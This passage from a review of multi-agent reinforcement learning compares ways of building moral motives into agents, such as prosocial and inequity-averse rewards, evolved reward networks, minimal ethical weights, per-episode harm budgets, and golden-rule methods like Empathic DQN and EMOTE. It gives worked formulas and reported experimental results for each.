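For the utilitarian, kindness and mixed agents, the Prisoner's Dilemma result follows from the reward table, since cooperating gives them a higher reward even against a defector. The deontological agent, however, has no preference after a defection, because the Q-values of both moves start at 0 and stay there however long it trains. Its steady cooperation with a defector presumably comes from how the program breaks ties. A different tie-breaking rule could have produced an agent that defects half the time.

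In the Prisoner's Dilemma, half of the equality agent's self-play runs ended in mutual defection, and it exploited the four cooperative types in 15–20% of runs. It even scored worse on equality than they did. Tennant and colleagues found that it learns slowly and gradually becomes fully cooperative with more rounds. One likely reason it learns slowly is that the co-player moves at random early in training. Both moves then earn the equality agent 0.7 on average, so it has little to learn from until the co-player's moves become less random.

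Slow learning explains the exploitation better than it explains the mutual defection. Against a steady cooperator, cooperating earns 1 and exploiting earns 0.4, so more training should reduce exploitation. But two equality agents that both defect already get the full reward of 1, and it isn't clear why they would stop defecting once they stop exploring.

Combining equality with kindness did not protect the mixed agent, which behaved almost exactly like the kindness agent. Based on single-round rewards, mutual defection becomes stable for the mixed agent once equality makes up more than 62.5% of the mixture. In the experiments, the agent became more defensive only when equality's share was very high, and it then cooperated less.

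Researchers have since trained language-model agents on the same kind of reward. Because each moral reward replaced the agent's own payoff, these experiments do not show how well an agent would follow the norm while also pursuing a task of its own.

### Social preferences

Social preferences keep the agent's own reward in the objective. Several standard formulas can be compared using one example, in which an agent has a return of 10 and its two co-players have 4 each.

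The simplest is the prosocial reward, a weighted average of the agent's own reward and the mean reward of the others:

uᵢ = (1 − w) rᵢ + w r̄

With w = 0.5, the agent gets 5 + 2 = 7. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) treats this as the linear form of social value orientation, a term from social psychology for how much a person weighs others' outcomes against their own. Weights are not always comparable between papers. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) uses the mean of the whole group, including the agent. That mean is 6 in our example, so a weight of 0.5 gives 8 instead of 7. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a scale on which 1 means valuing everyone equally, 0 means ignoring others and −1 means wanting to harm them.

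Another form of social value orientation sets a target for the ratio between the others' rewards and the agent's own. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, write it as

uᵢ = rᵢ − w |θ* − θ|, with θ = arctan(r̄ / rᵢ)

A target θ* of 45° means equal rewards. In the example, θ is about 22°, so the agent is 23° off target. Returns of 1,000 and 400 would give the same angle and so the same penalty, although the gap between them is a hundred times larger.

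Inequity aversion comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. It penalises differences in either direction:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The weight α applies when the agent is behind a co-player, and β applies when it is ahead. In the example, the agent is 6 ahead of each co-player. With β = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5/2 × (6 + 6) = 3, which reduces its reward to 7.

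The prosocial reward gave the same result. When an agent is ahead of everyone, the two formulas are the same, with β in place of w, but they differ when it is behind. Suppose the agent has 4 and the others have 10 each. A prosocial agent with w = 0.5 gets 7, because it benefits from the others' success. An inequity-averse agent with α = 0.5 gets 4 − 3 = 1, and it can gain by reducing what the others have.

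Wei and colleagues combine altruism and fairness in a single formula:

uᵢ = [(1 − w) rᵢ^ρ + w r̄^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With ρ = 1, the formula gives the prosocial reward. Lower values of ρ give more weight to whoever has less, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the smaller of the two rewards, which is 4 in the first example. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches a geometric mean, which already favours equal rewards, although Wei and colleagues describe ρ = 0 as indifference to inequality. In their experiments with Clean Up and Harvest, agents trained on the combined formula earned more in total than selfish or inequity-averse agents, and their rewards were more equal.

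As Mohamed and colleagues point out, all these formulas require the other agents' rewards. Outside a simulation, an agent may have to estimate those rewards.

### Guilt and envy in Clean Up and Harvest

Fehr and Schmidt wrote their formula for games with a single round. In a sequential social dilemma one agent may eat an apple now and another fifty steps later, so comparing rewards at each step would register inequality almost constantly. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues solved this in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* by comparing running totals that fade over time:

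eᵢ(t) = γλ eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly past rewards fade. They call aversion to being ahead guilt, and aversion to being behind envy. After trying a range of weights, they got their strongest results with α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt.

A guilt weight of 0.05 can outweigh the reward for eating an apple, because the penalty recurs at every step for as long as the agent's lead lasts. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used reward totals that fade by 2.5% per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.99 for the same two games. With these values, an agent that is ahead of everyone and eats one more apple loses 0.05 at that step, 0.05 × 0.975 at the next, and so on. The discounted sum is 0.05/(1 − 0.975 × 0.99), or about 1.4, which is more than the apple's reward of 1.

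Guilt worked best in Clean Up. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently and the group collected many apples. An agent penalized for being ahead can reduce its lead by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for the others to eat. Envy did not help in Clean Up.

The result was reversed in Harvest. Five guilty agents did only slightly better than selfish ones, but a single envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. It fined the agents that took too many apples, and they learned to take fewer. Each fine took 50 points from the target and 1 from the envious agent, so the group lost much of its gain to fines.

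Hughes and colleagues think that guilt and envy both work largely by shortening the delay between a selfish act and its consequences for the agent. A depleted orchard hurts an agent hundreds of steps later, but guilt or a fine arrives almost at once. Their experiments support this explanation, because the benefit disappeared when they delayed the guilt signal in Clean Up or the envy signal in Harvest.

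Guilty agents are easy to exploit, and cooperation lasts only if most of the group feels guilt. One envious agent is enough to sustain it, but envy gives that agent a reason to harm others whether or not they have done anything wrong. In a separate test, one player started with twice as many apples as the other. The envious player often pressed a button that destroyed the richer player's apples, although it gained nothing.

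### Agents that start out unequal

Comparing rewards makes sense if agents that behave alike earn alike. Demir and colleagues show what can happen when they don't. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, prisoner B has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. The table adds what each prisoner's payoff becomes under inequity aversion if both weights are 0.5:

| Moves | Payoffs (A, B) | With inequity aversion | Rescaled payoffs |
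|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −6 | −3.5, −8.5 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Only B defects | −3, −5 | −4, −6 | 0, 1 |
| Only A defects | 0, −8 | −4, −12 | 1, 0 |
| Both defect | −2, −7 | −4.5, −9.5 | 0.33, 0.33 |

B is behind in every outcome, even when it exploits A, so its guilt term is always zero. Its envy term is smallest when it exploits A, because the gap is only two years. With inequity aversion, B's gain from defecting rises from 1 to 2.5. A is always ahead, and its guilt term is large enough to make it cooperate whatever B does. The fairness term therefore leads B to exploit A.

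Demir and colleagues trained ten agents in Harvest, five of which earned 0.5 per apple and five 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving. With social value orientation, they used their beam, which removes an agent from the game for 25 steps, mainly on the high earners, because this narrowed the gap.

The remedy is to rescale each agent's reward to the range between its lowest and highest rewards so far before comparing agents. The last column of the table shows that, after rescaling, B is clearly ahead when it exploits A. Demir and colleagues also let the designer give a larger social weight to agents with more influence over the environment. With these changes and a way for agents to share information locally, both kinds of agent in Harvest became more cooperative, and the low earners no longer singled out the high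 earners.

After rescaling, the designer has to choose the weight again. The largest possible gap is now 1, so a guilt weight of 0.5 subtracts half a point from B's reward when it exploits A, which is less than the year B saves by doing so. B will cooperate with a cooperator only if the weight exceeds 1. Rescaling can also hide unfairness. An agent that has never received more than a few apples will seem to be doing well whenever it is near its own low maximum. The designer still has to decide which differences between agents are acceptable and which the norm should correct.

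### Choosing the weight by hand

In a small game, a designer can calculate how much weight the moral term needs. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma of Tennant and colleagues receives its own payoff plus w times its co-player's. Against a cooperator, it gets 3 + 3w by cooperating and 4 + w by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 1 + 4w by cooperating and 2 + 2w by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases when w exceeds 0.5. The same threshold applies to their versions of the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

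Designers cannot read the threshold weight for a game like Clean Up from a payoff table, so they usually try many weights and keep the one with the best results. They must decide how to measure those results, and the weight they choose may not suit another game.

Setting weights is even harder when the moral rewards come from different ethical theories. *Reinforcement learning under moral uncertainty* notes that such rewards may have no common unit. Multi-objective methods can find the efficient trade-offs between them but can't determine which one to choose. An experimenter may find it easier to decide how much influence each theory should have than to set weights on its rewards.

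### Letting the weight evolve

Wang and colleagues left the choice to a process modelled on natural selection. Each agent computed its intrinsic reward with a tiny neural network that took the recent rewards of all five players as input. The agents learned to act by ordinary reinforcement learning. Over a longer timescale, the system copied the more successful reward networks with small random changes.

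The results depended on the criterion for selecting reward networks. At first each agent had its own reward network, and selection favoured the networks of the agents that earned most. These networks came to reward selfish behaviour. Total reward stayed at about 0 in Clean Up, and in Harvest it rose only moderately above the 400 that agents got without any intrinsic reward.

Wang and colleagues then gave all five players in an episode the same reward network and selected networks by the group's total reward. This did as well as the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues had tuned by hand. Giving each player its own network also did well if cooperative agents mostly played with one another, but grouping them this way requires a reliable sign of who is cooperative.

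Different motives evolved in the two games, which is some evidence that no single setting suits every dilemma. In Clean Up, agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. The networks that evolved in Harvest were more complex, with two large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because the agents also had to keep one another from taking too many apples.

Even when evolution sets the weights, the designer still has to choose what to select for. Selecting for total reward ignores how the agents divide it, and equality tended to be lower in Clean Up even when the total was high. The method also assumes that every player in a group has the same motive, so it doesn't show how agents with the evolved motive would fare against a selfish newcomer.

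### Computing the smallest sufficient weight

*Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (Rodríguez Soto, 2023) proposes to guarantee that agents follow a norm by designing the environment so that ethical behaviour is in their own interest. Each agent receives R₀ + w(R_N + R_E), where R₀ is the task reward, R_N penalises norm violations and R_E rewards praiseworthy actions. A policy is ethical if it incurs the fewest possible penalties and earns the most possible praise. The designer looks for the smallest w at which every optimal policy is ethical, because a small weight interferes less with learning the task.

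Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, in *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies*, extend the method to several agents and work through the garbage example. An agent gets 20 for reaching its destination and −1 for every other step. It loses 10 for pushing garbage onto the other agent and gains 10 for putting it in a bin. The calculation goes as follows:

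1. Find the ethical policy for each agent, which is to take any garbage in its way to the bin.
2. Assume that the other agent already behaves ethically, and find every policy that would be optimal for this agent at some weight.
3. Take the two most ethical of these policies and find the weight at which they are equally good.
4. Use the largest weight that any agent needs, plus a small margin.

For the agent on the right, the ethical policy has an expected discounted return of 0.59 from the task and 2.4 from ethical rewards. The next most ethical policy never throws garbage at anyone but doesn't use the bin either, and its returns are 2.27 and 0. With an ethical weight of w, the two policies have the same total return when 0.59 + 2.4w = 2.27, so w = 0.7. The agent on the left gives up less by using the bin, so a weight of 0.49 is enough. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore set the weight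 to 0.71. Both agents, trained by independent Q-learning, learned to use the bin, which reduced their individual reward by about 6%.

The proof requires that each agent has a policy that is ethically best whatever the others do. Using the bin meets this condition, but equality in the Prisoner's Dilemma does not, because payoffs are equal only when an agent matches its co-player's move. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had no general test for the condition. The method also assumes that some agents can achieve the ethical goal without the rest, as when one rescuer is enough to save a drowning child. An agent then has least reason to help when the others already do, so a weight that works in that situation works in every other situation.

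Even where the conditions hold, the smallest weight leaves little room for error. At 0.71, the right-hand agent's ethical policy is worth 2.294, only about 1% more than the alternative's 2.27. The guarantee covers optimal policies, but an agent with slightly inaccurate value estimates could easily choose the alternative. In a complex environment, a designer would probably want a much larger margin and have to accept more interference with the task.

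### Averages and bad episodes

An agent trained on a weighted sum of rewards maximises an average over episodes, however well the weight is chosen. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, argue that an average is the wrong target for harms that later good conduct cannot undo. They trained agents in Craftax, a survival game where killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. An agent with no ethical term killed at least one harmless animal in 95% of episodes.

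They compared three ways of discouraging this:

- a fixed weight on a penalty for each kill;
- a weight that adjusts itself during training until the average number of kills falls within a limit;
- a budget of one kill per episode, beyond which the agent loses nearly all credit for its score in that episode.

| Method | Average score | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
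|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Self-adjusting weight | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Budget per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

The fixed weight looks worse here partly because it was light. It subtracted 1 point per kill, while a kill was worth about 2.5 points, so this agent killed more often overall. A heavier weight brought the worst tenth down to 1.18 kills, but the average score fell to 32.9. The comparison between the self-adjusting weight and the budget is fairer because their scores and kill rates were almost the same, and it shows a small difference.

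The difference was much larger in another task, where the agents were supposed to limit how much wood they took. The two agents had similar average scores, but the one with the self-adjusting weight broke the limit more than once in 55% of episodes, compared with 10% for the one with the budget. One of the training runs in this task collapsed, so the exact figures are less reliable.

Full compliance with the ban on killing lowered the score by about 16% under every method, including the budget, but the budget made very bad episodes rarer. Singh and colleagues tested the budget with a single learning agent and leave social dilemmas, where other agents learn and respond, to future work.

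## The golden rule as an imagined exchange of places

An agent with social preferences needs a measure of how well its co-player is doing, but a robot cannot observe a cat's reward. Following the golden rule, the robot can instead estimate how it would fare in the cat's place. Empathic DQN, an algorithm by Bussmann and colleagues, does this by constructing a swapped state, an imagined state in which the robot and the cat have exchanged places, and using the robot's own experience to estimate that state's value.

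### Two networks and a swapped state

The agent trains two neural networks. Q is an ordinary deep Q-network that estimates the agent's own return. Q_emp estimates a weighted average of the agent's own value and the value it would have in the co-player's place, and the agent acts on Q_emp. At each step it does the following:

1. Take the action with the highest Q_emp(s, a), or now and then a random one.
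2. Observe the reward r and the next state s′.
3. Locate the closest co-player and construct the swapped state s̃, which is s′ with the two of them in each other's positions.
4. Correct Q towards the agent's own target, y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′).
5. Correct Q_emp towards β·y + (1 − β)·γ max Q(s̃, a′).

The agent computes both maxima with a copy of Q that it refreshes only every 10,000 steps, which keeps the targets from shifting too quickly. The selfishness weight β ranges from 0, where the agent works only for what it takes to be the co-player's benefit, to 1, where it is an ordinary selfish learner.

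Suppose the robot is about to move to the square directly above the cat. In this game, whichever of the two is above harms the other, so the square is safe for the robot. In the swapped state the robot is below the cat, which it has learned from earlier collisions is dangerous. Q is therefore low for the swapped state, and this lowers Q_emp for the move without the designer having to mention harm to cats.

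The size of β decides how much the robot will give up. Take γ = 0.9 and a choice between a short path that endangers the co-player and a detour that does not:

| Route | Own target y | Value of swapped state | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 10 | 2 | 10 | 5.9 |
| Detour | 8 | 10 | 8 | 8.5 |

At β = 0.5, the short path comes to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 5.9 and the detour to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.5, so the robot takes the detour. The two are equal when 2β = 7.2(1 − β), at β ≈ 0.78, and a robot more selfish than that takes the short path.

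Bussmann and colleagues point out that such an agent can be seen as maximising an estimate of both agents' combined rewards, which is a utilitarian aim. However, the agent's own target includes the reward r for the current step, while the co-player's half counts only what the co-player stands to gain from the next state onwards. For example, when a human picks up the last battery in a room, there is nothing left to gain in the human's place, so the value of the swapped state drops to zero. Under this formula, a robot therefore does better by keeping the human just short of the battery than by stepping aside. The self-referenced agents of Mohamed and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating a co-player's reward at every step.

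Another oddity is that Q_emp takes its future values from Q, which assumes selfish behaviour. The agent therefore evaluates each move as if it would act considerately now and selfishly from then on. Its estimate of its own future rewards can include gains from harming the cat later, even if the agent never does so.

### Sparing the cat and sharing the batteries

Bussmann and colleagues ran each method five times in two gridworlds. In the room with the cat, the robot sees a 5 × 5 patch of floor around itself. The program constructs the swapped state by generating the patch the robot would see from the cat's position. Bussmann and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary DQN and a DQN with a fixed penalty for harming the cat.

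Robots with a lower β harmed the cat less often, but they also learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps, because the cat remained a danger to them. With more training, they learned to survive without harming it. The fixed penalty also reduced harm.

In the other gridworld, a robot and a human share nine batteries, and the human moves at random. An agent's first battery is worth 1.0, the next 0.9, the next 0.8 and so on. The robot can see how many batteries each has. The comparison agent here is a DQN whose reward the experimenters multiplied by the current equality score, so it earns less when the shares are unequal.

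As β fell, the robot collected fewer batteries and left more for the human. The fully selfish robot hoarded batteries, while at β = 0.25 it ended up with fewer than the human. Equality was highest at β = 0.5.

This game is a favourable test because sharing also raises the total reward. Nine batteries are worth 5.4 to a single owner, but a split of five and four is worth 4.0 + 3.4 = 7.4. An agent that only maximises the combined reward should therefore share almost equally. The result doesn't show that Empathic DQN would share fairly if inequality raised the total, as it can in Clean Up.

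### What the swap takes for granted

Some of the limits are practical. The experiments had only one co-player, which did not learn. The designer had to write code to identify the co-player and construct the swapped state, which offsets some of the work saved by not listing harms. The program also made the swap when the cat was outside the robot's view, using information a real robot would not have.

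Bussmann and colleagues suggest replacing the hand-written code with object detection and a learned model of the environment. With several co-players, they propose averaging the swapped values or taking the lowest one, which would give priority to whoever is worst off. They did not test these ideas.

The swap also treats the co-player as if it had the robot's skill. Taking the maximum over actions in the swapped state assumes that whoever is in the cat's place will make the best possible moves, but the cat moves at random. The swapped value therefore probably understates the danger to the cat, which may not dodge when the robot would.

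A more serious problem is that the robot can only recognise harms that it has suffered. In this gridworld the cat and the robot can hurt each other in the same way, but a heavy cleaning robot in a real house might never be harmed by a cat. Its Q-network would then predict no harm in the cat's place, and the robot would run the cat over at any β. So the method may fail when one agent is much stronger than the other, which is when the weaker one most needs protection.

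Bussmann and colleagues consider a robot that hasn't yet been in the co-player's situation. They suggest giving it an extra reward for visiting states like those it has imagined, so that it "walks a mile in another's shoes". This would help with unfamiliar situations, but not with harms the robot is immune to.

### When the other wants something else

The classic objection to the golden rule is that other people may not want what you want. In *Towards Empathetic Planning*, Shvo and McIlraith (2019) draw on a 1979 article by Milton Bennett to explain that the rule assumes others are similar, so it leaves no room for more than one perspective. They say it therefore leads to sympathy, by which they mean applying your own view of the world to someone else's situation, rather than empathy, which means seeing the situation from the other person's perspective.

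Empathic DQN makes the assumption in the last term of its target, where the agent substitutes its own value of the swapped state s̃ for the co-player's value of the real state s′. The two values are equal only if the agents have the same goals, among other conditions.

If they don't, lowering β makes matters worse. In the two-route example, suppose the co-player's tastes are the reverse of the robot's, so that the short path is worth 10 to the co-player and the detour 2. The robot still estimates these values as 2 and 10. At β = 0.5 it takes the detour, so it loses 2 points and the co-player loses 8. A robot with β above 0.78 would have taken the short path and left both better off.

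Shvo and McIlraith illustrate the difference between sympathy and empathy with Alice, who has panic disorder and avoids crowded buses. A sympathetic assistant assumes that she shares its model of the world and recommends the fastest route, on a crowded bus that she will never board. An empathetic assistant knows that another bus is nearly empty and that Alice believes it is crowded, so its plan includes telling her that the bus has room. Alice's beliefs and preferences both differ from the assistant's, and an imagined exchange of positions does not account for either difference.

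Shvo and McIlraith use planning rather than reinforcement learning. The assistant keeps a logical description of what Alice believes and searches for the best plan that she could carry out. They call an assistant empathetic enough for a task if, using only its model of Alice's beliefs and abilities, it finds the same best plans that she would. Its recommendation is then at least as good as any plan she could come up with alone. This modest standard is useful because the assistant can meet it without knowing everything that she thinks and feels.

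The researchers showed 40 people 12 written scenarios, nine with an empathetic assistant and three with a sympathetic one. On a five-point scale for how well the assistant had taken Alice's perspective, participants gave the empathetic assistant an average of 4.21 and the sympathetic one 1.72. Of the responses to the empathetic assistant, 82% agreed that it would be helpful. The study shows that people notice and value the difference. Because the researchers supplied Alice's goals, beliefs and preferences, it doesn't show that a machine can work out what she wants.

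### The silver and platinum rules

Bussmann and colleagues accept that the golden rule will often be too simple, for example when two people disagree about whether a food is disgusting or delicious. The researchers mention two alternatives to the rule.

The silver rule tells you not to do to others what you would not want them to do to you. One suggestion is to approximate it by having the agent empathise only with negative rewards. The agent could train a separate value network on its negative rewards alone, then use that network to evaluate the state in which it has swapped places with the other. A robot that is rewarded for being plugged into the wall would then have no reason to plug in a cat.

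The results would depend heavily on how the designer writes the reward. In the room with the cat, the robot never receives a negative reward, because being harmed only stops its positive ones. A robot that followed the silver rule in this form would expect no negative reward in the cat's place, so it would run the cat over. To prevent this, the designer would have to give the robot an explicit penalty for being harmed itself. The silver rule would also permit hoarding in the battery game, which has no negative rewards either.

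Under the platinum rule, an agent treats others as they would have it treat them, so it has to find out what they want. For this, Bussmann and colleagues suggest combining Empathic DQN with inverse reinforcement learning or with a reward model learned from feedback.

Potapov and Rodionov (2013) proposed an earlier method in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*. Their agent repeats one action in a given state for a while and counts how often that state recurs. It then tries another action and compares the counts. A co-player that benefits from the agent's action in that state will tend to steer events back to it, so a higher count suggests that the action benefits the co-player more. The agent adds these estimates of the co-player's benefit to its own reward.

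In small simulated environments, the co-player earned almost as much this way as when the agent received the co-player's true rewards. The agent did not need to see what the co-player was doing and did not assume that they were alike. But the method requires a co-player with enough influence to bring the state about again. It also requires a lot of repetition, and repeating a harmful action to see whether the victim stays away is unacceptable outside a simulation.

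### Finding the other's goal with one's own policy

An agent can use itself as a model of another agent without assuming that they share a goal. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) present such a method, self other-modeling, in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The agent infers the other's goal by working out which goal would have led it to act the same way.

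The agent's policy network takes as inputs the state, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal. After each move by the other player, the agent runs the same network from that player's position. It adjusts the guessed goal, usually ten times per step, to make the observed move more probable. It then uses the guess to choose its own next action. As in Empathic DQN, the agent imagines itself in the other player's place, but here the other player's goal can differ from its own.

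Raileanu and colleagues tested this in three two-player games. In a cooperative game with coins of three colours, each player had a secret colour, and both players earned points for coins of either secret colour and lost points for coins of the third. Agents with self other-modeling collected clearly more coins of their partner's colour than of the third colour. The comparison agents did not, although some of them could predict their partner's next move about half the time.

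In a competitive game, two players needed the same scarce ingredients for their recipes. The agents that modelled their opponents won about 75–80% of games against the other learning agents. These agents had a smaller advantage in the third game, where one player had to hold a door open for the other. Across the three games, agents correctly identified the other player's goal in roughly 60–80% of episodes.

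In the recipe game, the same estimate that helps a partner also helps to beat an opponent, and Shvo and McIlraith warn that empathy can be used to manipulate. Empathic DQN adds the motive to help separately, through β.

Self other-modeling only partly answers the objection about different tastes, because the agent infers the other player's goal by choosing from a fixed list of goals that it has learned to pursue itself. Raileanu and colleagues do not address cases where the other player has different rewards or abilities, which they leave to future work.

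### Inferring the other's rewards

Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, infer a co-player's rewards from its behaviour. They criticise Empathic DQN for assuming that the co-player has the same value function as the learner. They use "sympathy" and "empathy" in nearly the opposite way to Shvo and McIlraith. Their sympathetic agent learns the other agent's rewards, while Senadeera (2022), in *Empathetic Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describes empathy as projecting the other's state back onto oneself.

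The sympathetic agent watches a co-player that follows a fixed policy and trains a network to predict its actions. It treats the network's outputs as the co-player's action values, and recovers a reward by running the Q-learning equation backwards:

r = Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′)

After scaling the inferred rewards to match the total size of its own, it trains on

β·(own reward) + (1 − β)·(inferred reward)

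The selfishness weight now changes with the situation. The agent compares how well the two of them would do after its action:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−cρ))

Here ρ is the co-player's expected return minus the agent's own, divided by the largest such gap that any available action could produce. The constant c sets how strongly the agent reacts to this gap. If the action leaves both equally well off, β is 0.5. If it leaves the co-player far ahead, ρ is 1, and with c = 1, β rises to 0.73. If it leaves the co-player far behind, β falls to 0.27. The agent thus becomes more selfish when it is worse off than the co-player, which Empathic DQN cannot do because its β is fixed.

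One test was a version of Pac-Man with a single ghost. Pac-Man earned 50 points for harming the ghost and lost 500 if the ghost killed it. The sympathetic Pac-Man harmed the ghost less often and won more games than a selfish one. Senadeera and colleagues suspect that always avoiding the ghost is an easier policy to learn. In the smallest maze, β averaged 0.27 when Pac-Man harmed the ghost and 0.86 when the ghost killed Pac-Man. The value of 0.86 is higher than the formula should allow with c = 1, so the agent's predictions of the available outcomes were presumably inaccurate.

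In another test, only the learning agent could open a door that the co-player needed, and it lost 1 point for doing so. A selfish agent had no reason to help, but the sympathetic one generally opened the door.

The inferred rewards were less convincing. In the smallest maze, the ghost's inferred reward was −290 for being harmed but −257 for merely taking a step. In the door game, the co-player's inferred reward for the door opening was 10.8 in one layout and −2.3 in another, although the open door helped it in both. This is a standard difficulty with inverse reinforcement learning. Someone who walks from A to B may want to reach B or get away from A, and you can't tell which from the walk alone.

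### Learning the exchange

*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023, preprint) combines inferring the other's wishes with the golden rule's reliance on one's own experience. It gives the example of someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice. When they see another person enjoying liquorice, they can understand the enjoyment by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate.

The method replaces the hand-coded swap with a neural network, the imagination network. It takes the state as the co-player sees it, s_i, and produces an imagined state s_e. The agent feeds s_e into a copy of its own Q-network and reads off the values. Training adjusts the imagination network to reduce

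(1 − δ)·(error in predicting the co-player's action) + δ·(difference between s_i and s_e)

The first part pushes the network towards an imagined state in which the learner itself would do what the co-player did. The second part keeps the changes small, so that features such as walls stay the same. If the learner wants green pellets and the co-player moves left towards a red one, the network learns to recolour the red pellet green. The learner then uses its own value for moving towards green as its estimate of the co-player's value for moving towards red. It recovers the co-player's rewards with the same backwards equation as before.

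With δ = 1, the imagined state would be identical to the real one, and the agent would assume that the co-player wants exactly what the agent wants, which is the assumption behind the golden rule. High values of δ worked well, and in one game δ started at 1 and was lowered only once the network could reproduce the state accurately. The agent therefore started by assuming similarity and then learned the exceptions.

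The 2024 conference version, by Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, tests EMOTE inside the sympathy framework, where the imagination network replaces the older model of the co-player. In two assistive games, the agent can open a door for the co-player. In two adversarial games, a button temporarily lets the agent harm the co-player for points. EMOTE can transform each square separately or the whole image at once. The last column is for a swap the designers wrote by hand, which exchanges the colours of the two agents' pellets and hides the button.

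| Measure | Selfish | Sympathy | EMOTE, by square | EMOTE, whole image | Hand-coded swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door opened, assistive 1 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Door opened, assistive 2 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Harm to co-player, adversarial 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Harm to co-player, adversarial 2 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Wins, adversarial 1 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
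| Wins, adversarial 2 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Most of these rates have margins of around ±0.1 to ±0.15. EMOTE's clearest advantage over the sympathy agent is in the first adversarial game, where EMOTE did much less harm and won more often. In that game, the sympathy agent had failed to infer that the co-player disliked being harmed. In the second assistive game, EMOTE opened the door about twice as often as the sympathy agent or the hand-coded swap, so a designer's idea of which things correspond isn't always the most useful one. The hand-coded swap still did the least harm in both adversarial games.

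Consideration had a price in the second adversarial game, where every considerate agent won far less often than the selfish one.

Senadeera and colleagues also compared EMOTE with three existing inverse reinforcement learning methods, in a game where the learner could take pellets that were useless to it but valuable to two co-players. A selfish learner took an average of 2.38 of the first co-player's pellets per game. With EMOTE it took 1.88 or 1.75, depending on the version, and with the best of the older methods it took 1.87. The difference in behaviour between EMOTE and the best older method was small, but EMOTE inferred more plausible rewards, consistently giving each co-player's own pellets a positive value.

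Another advantage is that people can inspect the imagined states. In the adversarial games, pressing the button reverses which player can harm the other. When the button was off, the imagined state usually had it on, and vice versa. Nobody had programmed this exchange of places. The network had learned from the co-player's behaviour that the co-player faces the same danger when the button is on as the learner does when it is off.

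EMOTE needs access to the co-player's observations and actions, and a separate imagination network for each co-player. It also assumes that everything the co-player values has a counterpart in the learner's experience. Senadeera and colleagues acknowledge that the method would work poorly if one agent collects objects and the other wants to explore, or if the co-player's goals are much more complex than the learner's.

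Even when the counterparts exist, EMOTE assumes that both agents care about them to a similar degree. This assumption keeps the two sets of rewards on a common scale, so the learner can add them together. But a co-player that needs a red pellet to survive may walk towards it just as a co-player with a mild liking for red would. In both cases, EMOTE would give the red pellet roughly the value that the learner puts on a green one.

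EMOTE was not tested against Empathic DQN. In the Empathic DQN experiments, the co-players moved at random, which gives an observer no information about what the cat wants, so the agent can rely on little except the assumption that the cat is like itself.

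## Judging another agent's welfare from one's own experience

Computing most social preferences requires the co-players' rewards, which agents can rarely observe outside a simulation. Wei and colleagues, for example, assume that every agent knows the others' rewards. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) notes that access to others' reward functions may not be feasible in realistic games. Mohamed and colleagues point out that cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another.

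One response is to narrow what the agent cares about. According to *SocialDriveGen* (2025), a paper on generating traffic scenarios, drivers generally cannot observe another vehicle's goal, so their concern can realistically cover only things like the other driver's safety and comfort. This seems reasonable on the road, where a near-collision is bad for any driver, whatever their destination. But the agent still needs a way to quantify the other driver's safety.

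Mohamed and colleagues have each agent judge a co-player's welfare by estimating the reward it would itself have received in the co-player's place, which they call self-reference. During training, each agent receives every co-player's observations and actions, but only its own rewards. Empathic DQN, a forerunner, evaluates an imagined state that the designer has to write code to construct, whereas a self-referenced agent evaluates what actually happened to the co-player, as the co-player observed it.

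### From one agent's apples to another's

The agent assesses a co-player in five steps:

1. It trains a network f to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next.
2. It applies f to the co-player's observations and actions. The output r̂ is its estimate of the co-player's reward at that step.
3. It keeps a fading running total e of these estimates, as inequity-averse agents do with true rewards.
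4. It adds a look-ahead, x = e + wγV(o′). Here V is the agent's own critic, the network that estimates its future return, and o′ is what the co-player observes next.
5. It uses x in an ordinary social preference, in place of the co-player's true total.

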